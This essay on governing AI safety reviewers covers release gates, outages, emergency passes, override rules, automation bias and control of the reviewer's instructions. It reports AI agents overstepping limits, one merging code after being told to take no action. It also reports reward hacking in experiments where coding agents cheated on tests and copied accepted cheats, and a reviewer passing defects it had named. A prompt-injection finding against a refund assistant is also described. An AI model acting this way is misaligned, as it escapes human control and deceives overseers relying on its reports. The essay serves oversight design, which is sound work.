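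Manji had decided some of these cases before telling an agent to submit the approval, and had left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. The reviews of the other 192 merges may not have been purely human either, since one engineer reported using agents to draft reviews and then checking their findings. The company has three engineers, including Manji, who directed many of the agents and wrote the paper with help from Claude. The 27 percent figure therefore doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere, but any company whose agents use employees' accounts could have the same gap in its records.

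An AI reviewer should have an account that no employee or other agent can use, and the gate should accept the reviewer's verdict only from that account. If the rules also require a person's approval, the person should give it through a login that no agent holds. Manji points out that separate accounts are not enough on GitHub, because the permission that lets an agent propose changes also lets it submit reviews. The approval rule therefore has to exclude agents' reviews, for example by counting only approvals from named people. Bashi AI had not yet tested this fix.

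Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. One of Manji's agents was told to do research and take no action, but it merged two changes anyway. Of the 45 standing corrections that Manji's company wrote for its agents, technical mechanisms fully enforced only 3 and partly enforced 7, while the other 35 existed only as text.

Tying an approval to an exact revision means that reviewers must approve again whenever the code changes. In the audit, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because someone changed the code afterwards, affecting 84 of 332 merges. In 29 cases the new revision only brought the change up to date with the main codebase. One engineer described the effort of approving again in such cases as "close to zero", which means the second approval involved little review. An AI reviewer can repeat the whole review just as thoroughly each time, so there is little reason to let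 its old verdict carry over.

Conditional approvals are riskier. The same engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", and GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals. Both changes went into the codebase with the condition unmet. Language models often attach similar conditions to their verdicts. The gate should treat "safe if refunds go only to the original card" as a refusal until the team has added that restriction and the reviewer has checked the new version.

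### When the verdict is late

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US law requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identifies two weaknesses. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on the centre's capacity to complete evaluations on time. Khan notes that eight days later Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

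Suppose an evaluator can finish 8 evaluations a quarter. If developers submit 10 models, 2 are released without evaluation, and if they submit 20, 12 are. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, but a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could improve its chances by sending incomplete evidence near the deadline or submitting at the busiest time of year.

A deadline is still useful, but the release should not go ahead automatically when it expires. As with a time-limited block on a model release, a named person must then either extend the hold and give a reason or take responsibility for ending it. The clock should start only when the evidence is complete.

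The retailer could give its AI reviewer an hour for each launch. If no verdict arrives within the hour, the software alerts the risk office and the launch waits. A colleague of the engineer could instead approve a low-risk change, such as a spelling correction in a reply template. Teams should expect a longer wait for unusually large releases, so that the time limit doesn't make the review shallower.

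### When the reviewer is down

An outage delays the reviewer's verdict on every release at once. Letting releases through during an outage can look harmless on average. At the company with 500 deployments a year, of which 4 percent are unsafe, 5 deployments a year would go out unreviewed if the reviewer were down 1 percent of the time. About 0.2 of those would be unsafe, far fewer than the 2 unsafe ones that the reviewer misses anyway.

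That estimate assumes that outages are unrelated to the releases. But a team may save a doubtful launch for a day when nobody can check it, or a badly built release may itself crash the reviewer. Holding five deployments for a few hours does less harm than letting a release like that through, so the gate should stay closed during an outage. OpenAI is moving in this direction for its internal AI workloads. According to EconoTimes, each category would need a valid safety case, and software would automatically stop any workload without one, though the company has given no timetable.

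The gate also has to detect when a required result is missing. Manji notes that GitHub's protection accepts a required check that ends as "skipped" or "neutral", although this never happened during the audit. A reviewer that can't run should therefore report a failure. In a separate incident on 1 October, a script at Bashi AI read a summary of the test results instead of the result of the required test, and merged four changes as though they had passed. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test under way before the merge. The company has since changed the script to look up the required test on the exact revision.

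Even during an outage, the company must be able to switch a product off, and it should be able to go back to an earlier version that already has a valid credential. If that version turns out to be dangerous, the risk office can revoke its credential. A company that can't wait for repairs could keep a second reviewer ready, but it should measure that reviewer's errors in advance, because a weaker, untested model would make review easier to pass during each outage.

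### When waiting is dangerous

Sometimes a release must go out before a full review, as when thieves are already using a flaw in the refund code. Teams are usually tempted to switch off the gate until the crisis is over. Bashi AI partly did this during a security emergency at the end of September, when it suspended enforcement around individual merges. The script that misread the test results caused its damage in this period because no other check was left to catch the mistake.

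That week, 17 merges went into the protected parts of Bashi AI's codebase without meeting both conditions, 16 of them under the recorded emergency. Of the 17, 13 were approved afterwards and 4 were never approved.

An emergency pass avoids both problems. It is a credential that lets only one exact version through the gate. It should record that the reviewer refused the release or had not finished the review, and it should expire after, say, 24 hours. The software can alert the risk office well before then. If nobody has completed the review when the pass expires, the company should switch off the affected feature or return to an earlier safe version, whichever does less harm. Restoring the old refund code would reopen the flaw the thieves were using.

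The person who can issue the pass has to be reachable at any hour, since the Philadelphia trial shows that a slow route can harm someone with an urgent need. The reviewer can still help during an emergency by checking first for the few faults that would make it worse. In the refund case, it could spend five minutes confirming that the fix doesn't send money to a new destination and leave the rest of the review for later.

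### Resubmitting after a refusal

A team might resubmit the same release after a refusal. The gate should match the release's hash to the earlier refusal and return that refusal without running the reviewer again, so an unchanged release can proceed only through an override.

A changed release should get a new review, but even a trivial edit changes the hash, so the gate should require the release to pass two checks. The first is a full review of the new version, done without access to the earlier verdict so that the old refusal doesn't influence it. The second compares the two versions only to determine whether the team has removed the fault that caused the refusal.

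A person should also review a release when a team keeps resubmitting it. If the reviewer wrongly passes one unsafe release in ten, two independent attempts give an unsafe release a 19 percent chance of passing. The retailer could allow one resubmission and send any further version to the risk office with the full history. By then, an honest team with a difficult fault may welcome the help.

The refusal history has to be tied to the product rather than the ticket. If the support team closes the refused launch and opens a new one called "refund assistant pilot", the gate should still find the earlier refusal, because the new package contains most of the same code and requires the same permission to issue refunds.

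## Deciding who may override a refusal, and how

Once the gate works, a refused release can go ahead unchanged only if someone overrides the refusal. Whoever can do that makes the final decision, so a company should decide who it is before the first dispute. The leading AI developers have published rules for overruling safety advice about their own models, although that advice comes from people.

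### Who can overrule safety advice at three AI companies

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group examines a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI must document the group's reasoning and promises to publish its own reasoning for major deployments, but its decision rules don't require the CEO to answer the group's objections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers to the same rules.

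OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's power is set out in the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring (Delaware News, 2025). Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of its commercial arm. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, says the committee has real power but doubts that it has the will to use it. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

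Both bodies depend on staff to find problems. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If a company did remove such a team, its advisers would lose much of their evidence, even though their formal powers would stay the same.

Anthropic gives the decision to two people. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, internal experts draft a Risk Report and collect colleagues' criticism of it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They must send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board.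 The board and the Trust must both approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already pose. This extra check is sensible because any developer with a careless rival can make that argument. The policy includes no rule for what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree.

At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A separate council on artificial general intelligence brings together senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* summarises the company's safety rules as requiring an internal body to approve a written safety case before broad deployment. Formally, that body can stop a release by refusing approval, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only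 recommend against one. This power is a weaker check if the body's members need the launch to succeed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, calls the framework's governance section "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's decision rules give an AI reviewer no vote and no right to an answer, and Google mentions no AI member when it describes its forum and council. An AI reviewer comes closest to having a formal role in OpenAI's monitoring of training. OpenAI says that detectors inspecting the model's internal activity pass suspicious cases to a series of AI investigators, which can raise an alarm. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't disprove a critical alarm within 30 minutes. However, the research team, whose work the pause would interrupt, is one of the three teams that judge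 the alarm.

### A veto that nobody can lift

The strongest authority a company could give an AI reviewer is a veto that no one can override. The main argument for it is that a promise means little if the person who made it can cancel it under pressure. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its commitment to pause training, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member explaining that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship has passed the Sirens. An AI reviewer could similarly refuse orders to lift a block, since it has no shares in the company and no launch bonus.

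A veto is also a limited power, because a reviewer that can only refuse can't launch a product or spend money. The worst it can do is leave things as they are. Alexander Hamilton defended the US president's veto on similar grounds in *Federalist* No. 73 (1788), arguing that preventing bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. But two thirds of each house of Congress could override that veto, and he thought presidents would use it more readily for that reason. The same may be true of an AI safety reviewer, since a company that can't overrule its reviewer has a strong motive to choose a lenient one. The possibility of an override doesn't make a veto worthless, since Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of ordinary presidential vetoes.

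The first argument against making refusals final is that reviewers make mistakes. At the company with 500 deployments a year, 24 of the 42 refusals are wrong, and without an override those 24 teams would have to change a safe product until the reviewer passed it. Leaving things as they are can also do harm, as it did to patients in Philadelphia who waited days for a drug. Finally, a reviewer who can keep refusing can end up making the team's decisions. If a reviewer rejects every refund limit above $50, the support team will eventually propose $50, and the reviewer will have set the limit without any right to propose one.

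The developers' own principles for their models support the same conclusion. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight and correction of AI. Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but its objections should be aimed at not participating rather than at steering the outcome. The constitution also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people can't take back. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (since revised), the company's public description of how its models should behave, told them not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals of their own, and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, the company's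 leaders give human control as the reason to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people.

None of this rules out a reviewer that the company has authorized to block releases, since the company can withdraw that authority. But it is a strong reason against allowing a refusal that no person can reverse, especially when the deployment under review would retrain or replace the reviewer.

A company probably can't create a veto that no one can override. It owns the servers, and an administrator can remove the rule that enforces the veto, just as one can remove HashiCorp's strictest policies. Only someone outside the company, such as a regulator, could make the veto binding. An internal ban on overrides mostly means that the first override will happen without a procedure.

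### Testing a costly, recorded override

A compromise is to let people override the reviewer but require them to give their reasons in writing. The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from medicine. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues prompted doctors at some practices to justify in writing any antibiotic they prescribed for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. The patient's record then showed the reason, or noted that the doctor had given none. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23 to 5 percent at these practices and from 24 to 13 percent at the control practices. A year after the prompts stopped, most of the difference between the groups had disappeared.

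In that trial nearly every override was a mistake, so fewer overrides meant better decisions. But a safety reviewer is often wrong, and people have to tell its correct refusals from its wrong ones. Suppose managers at the company with 500 deployments reverse 80 percent of refusals regardless of merit. Rates like this are common for soft warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. The managers would release 14.4 of the 18 unsafe deployments that the reviewer caught, and its 2 misses would bring the total to 16.4. More careful managers might reverse 90 percent of the wrong refusals and 10 percent of the correct ones, which would bring the total to 3.8. The table uses the earlier costs, where delaying a safe deployment costs C and releasing an unsafe one costs 50C.

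| Refusals reversed | Unsafe deployments released | Safe deployments still blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 24 | 124C |
| 80% of all refusals | 16.4 | 4.8 | 825C |
| 90% of false blocks, 10% of correct ones | 3.8 | 2.4 | 192C |
| 90% of false blocks, 2% of correct ones | 2.4 | 2.4 | 120C |

Even the careful managers do worse than a company that never overrides refusals. They save 21.6C in delays, but their 1.8 extra unsafe deployments cost 90C. To do better than that company, they would have to reverse fewer than 2.4 percent of the correct refusals, which would be hard for anyone.

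This supports an absolute veto only if every delay causes the same loss. For a single refusal, an override is worthwhile only if the probability that the deployment is unsafe falls below the threshold for blocking, which is about 2 percent here. That probability starts at 43 percent for a refused deployment. To lower it to 2 percent, managers need evidence that is 37.5 times as likely to turn up for a safe deployment as for an unsafe one. If the release is a security fix and the loss from waiting is 20C, the threshold rises to 29 percent, and evidence less than twice as likely for a safe deployment is enough. Overrides should therefore be rare for ordinary launches and much easier to justify when waiting is dangerous.

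Requiring a second signature helps if the two people judge independently, but adds nothing if a deputy signs whatever the boss has signed. Suppose an override needs both signatures, and each person would reverse 90 percent of false blocks and 10 percent of correct ones. If they judge independently, they reverse 81 percent of the false blocks and 1 percent of the correct ones, and the total cost falls to 114C. If their judgements correlate at 0.5, the total cost is 153C, which is again worse than never overriding.

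A human override of this kind answers the objections to an AI veto, since people can correct the reviewer's mistakes and keep control of it. It only partly addresses the worry about pressure, since paperwork won't deter a company with a lot to gain from a launch. The company might hold back if it had to convince people who gain nothing from the launch and knew that its reasons would go to someone the CEO can't dismiss.

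### A rule for overrides

A company could adopt this rule:

1. Only a named person outside the release team may override a refusal, and that person's pay must not depend on the launch.
2. The person must answer each of the reviewer's findings separately, in writing and with evidence.
3. A second person from a different reporting line must also sign, after reading the reviewer's report and forming a view before seeing the first person's reasons.
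4. The two have five working days to decide, or a few hours in an emergency. If they haven't both signed by then, the refusal stands. An override covers one exact version and expires after 30 days.
5. The board, or an outside body for the most dangerous releases, receives the refusal and the reasons before the release goes ahead.
6. Nobody may edit the reviewer's report or replace it with a summary. People who disagree with it can attach their own comments.

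The last point would have ensured that Google's leaders saw the reviewers' recommendation in the Bard case, whatever else anyone added to the document.

An override is justified only if the finding is wrong or waiting would do more harm than the fault. If the company says it has fixed the fault, that is a reason for a new review. The company should write down in advance what evidence would count. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical post from August 2026, complains that OpenAI would resume work once its safeguards met a "Critical standard" that it had never published. The post points out that a company can follow such a process perfectly without outsiders learning anything.

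Suppose the retailer's reviewer refuses the refund assistant on two findings, the flaw with instructions hidden in emails and a tendency to refund the same order twice. The team lead asks for an override. On the double refunds, the lead disproves the finding by showing that the payment provider rejects duplicates and that the test environment had this protection switched off. On the emails, the lead writes that real customers are unlikely to try this. But the reviewer attached a transcript in which the trick worked, and the lead doesn't explain why it would fail after launch, so the head of the risk office declines to sign. If the rule had required only "a business justification", the lead's good answer on refunds might have been enough to override both findings.

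The CEO of a frontier developer can usually dismiss everyone who might sign an override, so one signature should come from the board or from a body like Anthropic's Trust. The Trust must already approve decisions that rely on marginal risk, and extending that requirement to every override of a safety refusal would be a modest change.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, goes further and proposes that four groups should each have to approve any risky deployment. It argues that such vetoes would have prevented the Challenger launch, which is plausible only if the engineers themselves had held the veto, because their managers withdrew the refusal. Four vetoes would also block many more safe releases. If each group independently refused 5 percent of them, together they would block about 19 percent, or 89 of the company's 480 safe deployments. Requiring several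 signatures for an override would be much less of a burden, because at most 42 deployments a year would need them.

### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

NASA has used a similar system for about twenty years. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven, because foam had damaged its wing at launch. In August the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that managers had in effect required worried engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe. The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority would grant waivers from technical requirements.

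NASA's version has separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health, which run from individual projects up to headquarters. If a project manager and a technical authority disagree, NASA's procedures have them set out the facts they agree on, each side's position and the reasons for it. They then take the dispute together to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the administrator. A company should copy the joint statement of facts, because the team lead and the risk office would have less to argue about if they had to agree on what the email transcript showed.

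NASA also lets a project manager proceed at risk while a dispute moves up the hierarchy, provided the higher authority knows. This rule carries over less well, because it suits a design choice that engineers can change next month but not an AI release that can cause harm within an hour. A refused release should therefore wait until the dispute is resolved.

When a decision puts lives at risk, NASA also requires consent from the people taking the risk or their representatives. Unlike astronauts, a retailer's customers and the people a misused AI model might harm can't give that consent, which is the best reason to notify someone outside the company of an override.

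### Protecting people who back a refusal

A signature is a weak safeguard if people are afraid to withhold it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether such fear is justified. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) gave the company's first account on 1 October, that the three had violated its protocols. A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied this in an open letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, two of which oversee releases.

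*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides. Korbak reported that the company's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, but gave no further details.

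Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Both could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work the company asked for. Neither side claims that the dismissals punished a refusal to approve a release. Still, the letter warns that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that fear could arise whatever OpenAI's motives were. An employee deciding whether to back a refusal knows that three people lost their jobs, at least one of them over contact with an outside evaluator, but doesn't know exactly what the company prohibited.

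Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But the protection from retaliation covers people who report a breach of the policy, so it may not cover someone who declines to sign an override or argues in a meeting that the AI reviewer is right.

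A company should therefore protect these people explicitly. For a year after someone backs a refusal or withholds a signature, the company could bar their dismissal or demotion unless a board committee approves it after hearing both sides. The committee could still approve a dismissal for a real leak. The company should also write down what staff may tell outside evaluators and name someone who can settle doubtful cases within a day. The committee can then check any accusation of oversharing against a written rule. The retailer has no safety committee, but the director who chairs its audit committee could do the job.

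## Keeping people from treating the reviewer's approval as proof of safety

Override rules matter only when the reviewer refuses to approve a deployment. The reviewer approves most deployments, and people who trust it may then stop looking for problems it missed.

### CrowdStrike's validator

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An automated checker called the Content Validator had passed it.

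CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a new type of detection rule to its software. The definition of the new type listed 21 inputs, but the program that ran the rules supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value for that input. The validator had passed this rule because it checked rules on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the program looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

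In its preliminary report, CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the rules: tests done before the first release in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of earlier releases. None was evidence about this fault. The tests and the four earlier releases all used a wildcard in the 21st place, so they would have succeeded whether or not the program could read that input. The validator relied on the same mistaken definition as the rule it was checking. OpenAI's favourable metrics for GPT-4o gave similar reassurance, though they could not detect the problem with that model.

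CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages. By 29 July about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online. The company now tests every new rule, sends it first to a small group of machines, and then widens the release gradually, pausing between steps to check for problems. It also lets customers choose when and where they receive these updates.

### Why people stop checking

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer's mistaken refusal can lead to errors of commission, and a mistaken approval can lead to errors of omission. The latter are harder to notice because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

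Trusting the reviewer can also seem reasonable. At the company with 500 deployments a year, the reviewer passes 458, of which 2 are unsafe. A manager who signs every approval without reading it will be right 456 times and may go six months between mistakes. If a proper check takes two hours, finding those two would mean spending 916 hours a year checking every approval. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have independent reason to rely on it. The gap widens as satisfactory results accumulate, and severe failures may be too rare to close it.

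The best recent experiments with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

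Some of that gap comes from the doctors missing good advice that the comparison group received on every case. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that American clinicians scored 7 to 10 points higher with AI than with conventional resources alone. Losing a benefit of that size on half the cases would account for 3 to 5 of the 14 points. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors, but it suggests that the wrong advice itself lowered scores, even among doctors trained to distrust it.

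*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage more directly. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answers with its sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

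Most of those 17 reversals happened when physicians thought at least one source supported the AI. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of those 23 cases, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought no source did. The numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have read its sources more generously. Still, companies should be careful about assuming that a reviewer's evidence protects them from its mistakes. An approval with six transcripts attached looks more thorough than a bare "pass", even if none of the six tests for the fault that matters.

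Experts make the same mistake when judging images. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 percent. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent) and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but the estimates that resulted from them were further from the truth when time was short.

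An AI review can also narrow a person's search without persuading them of anything false. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted faults. When they started from a ChatGPT review, they looked mainly at the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than when they worked alone, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Even a review that pointed out every planted fault didn't make them faster, because they still had to check each comment. Today's models would find more of the serious faults than the GPT-4 used in that study, but a person who looks only where the model points will still miss any fault the model overlooks.

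### Whether accountability helps

Making people answer for a decision should encourage them to check it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported in 1996 that people who saw themselves as accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite this finding to support their comprehension audits.

A later study by the same group is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A company therefore can't expect much from a line on the approval form saying the signer is responsible.

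Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signals that were not there. Someone who signs a bad release may sincerely remember checking it even if they did not, so the company should record which files the signer opened rather than rely on their memory.

### Losing the skill to check

People who rarely review anything without AI may get worse at reviewing. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this in randomised experiments published in 2026, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI averaged about 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI use brought no significant gain in efficiency on average and impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. An engineer would need these skills to question an AI reviewer's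 verdict. But the experiments studied people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, comes closer to that question. Four centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during the examination, and the researchers compared only examinations done without it. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI's introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

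This was an observational study, so something else may have caused part or all of the fall. The patients could have differed, or the doctors could have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A simpler explanation is that the doctors had come to expect a prompt and searched less actively without one. The result would be much the same for a company whose AI reviewer is down for a day.

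Engineers have also learned from code review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 62 percent agreed that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted coding, and 19 percent disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether reviewing had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase.

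### How one wrong approval spreads

AI agents can also treat an approval as permission. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to cheat and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. In team experiments, agents could read their colleagues' earlier submissions, which an automated test had usually marked as accepted or rejected. Vaid ran 20,111 agents across 17 experiments. The table gives results from several separate experiments for GPT-5.6 Luna, the most heavily tested model.

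| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

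The acceptance label explains much of the effect, but other agents can also learn how to pass from the cheat itself. That is probably why 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat after its review used one themselves, even though the AI reviewer had approved only 1 of the 172 cheats.

The effect varies by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another group's experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one good result doesn't guarantee others. All the tasks were programming problems with a single impossible test, whereas real projects can usually be completed honestly. In most experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat.

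Merged code poses a risk because it serves as a record of what a company's reviewer accepts. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues had noticed language models repeating a poor pattern from existing code. If the retailer's reviewer wrongly passes a shortcut that skips a refund check, coding agents may copy the shortcut into other products. If the company discovers a wrong approval, it should remove the code and search for copies, since a note saying the approval was a mistake may not be enough. It should also keep rejected submissions where other agents can't read them, although Vaid has not tested whether that stops the copying. Warnings should go out as soon as someone has a serious doubt, because they worked much better before acceptance than after it.

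### Who takes the blame

Many companies will still have a person sign off on releases that an AI has reviewed. If a release causes harm, that person can end up taking the blame while everyone else is protected. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for a system they could not understand or control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

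Suppose the retailer's risk manager has an hour each Friday to sign off on nine launches that the AI reviewer has passed. Thieves later exploit one of them, and investigators find the manager's name on the approval. The manager had less than seven minutes for that launch and no practical way to find the flaw. If the retailer disciplined the manager, the next person would still have only an hour to sign off on nine launches.

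A fairer rule would hold signers responsible for what they had the time, evidence and authority to check. Whoever decided to rely on the reviewer should be responsible for its expected misses. At the company with 500 deployments a year, an executive who gives real authority to a reviewer with a 10 percent miss rate has accepted about 2 unsafe deployments a year, and should say so in writing when making that decision. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people making high-stakes decisions with AI justify them in their own words. For a release, the signer could write what they examined and what they took on trust. A signer who can't say what they examined hasn't reviewed anything, and the company should stop counting the signature as a human check.

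The AI reviewer's report should be equally specific. It could read "no fault found in the payment code; email access not tested" instead of "approved". The software should also flag any unresolved concern to a person, because an AI may describe a fault and pass the work anyway. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku at a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong code changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect.

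### Who controls the gatekeeper

Product teams can't choose a lenient reviewer if they don't control the reviewer, but this concentrates power in whoever writes its instructions. To make forty human reviewers ignore privacy problems, a manager would have to tell all forty, and some would object or leave a record. With an AI reviewer, the manager can add one sentence to the instructions, and that sentence will affect every later review.

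The change could be hard to spot from the outside. Suppose 5 of the 20 unsafe deployments proposed at the company each year involve privacy, and the reviewer normally catches 90 percent of all unsafe deployments. If someone instructs it to treat privacy findings as advice, refusals fall from 42 to about 37 or 38 a year, while unsafe releases rise from 2 to 6 or 7. Few people would notice one fewer refusal every three months. Someone with the same power could also hold up a rival manager's product by having the reviewer demand more evidence.

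In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a single unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that had bypassed its review process. It then published the instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. Users noticed the problem within hours because Grok's odd answers were public, but a reviewer that wrongly approves a release attracts no such attention.

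Two people in different reporting lines, one of them outside the risk office, should therefore have to approve any change to the reviewer's instructions. Staff should be able to read every version, except for details that would help someone evade the tests. Before a change takes effect, the board should receive a list of the past verdicts that the change would reverse. In the privacy example, the list would show four or five refusals becoming passes, which is much easier to question than a slightly lower total.

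### Recording the human verdict first

A person who decides before seeing the AI's verdict can't simply copy it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Explanations reduce it less reliably and can even increase it, though they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

Recent trials give only modest support for having people form their own opinion before seeing an AI's. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it before scored 85 percent and those who saw it after scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, seeing the AI's opinion first was better by about 9 points. But the trial didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, and people who rely on generally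 good advice will do well in such a test. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

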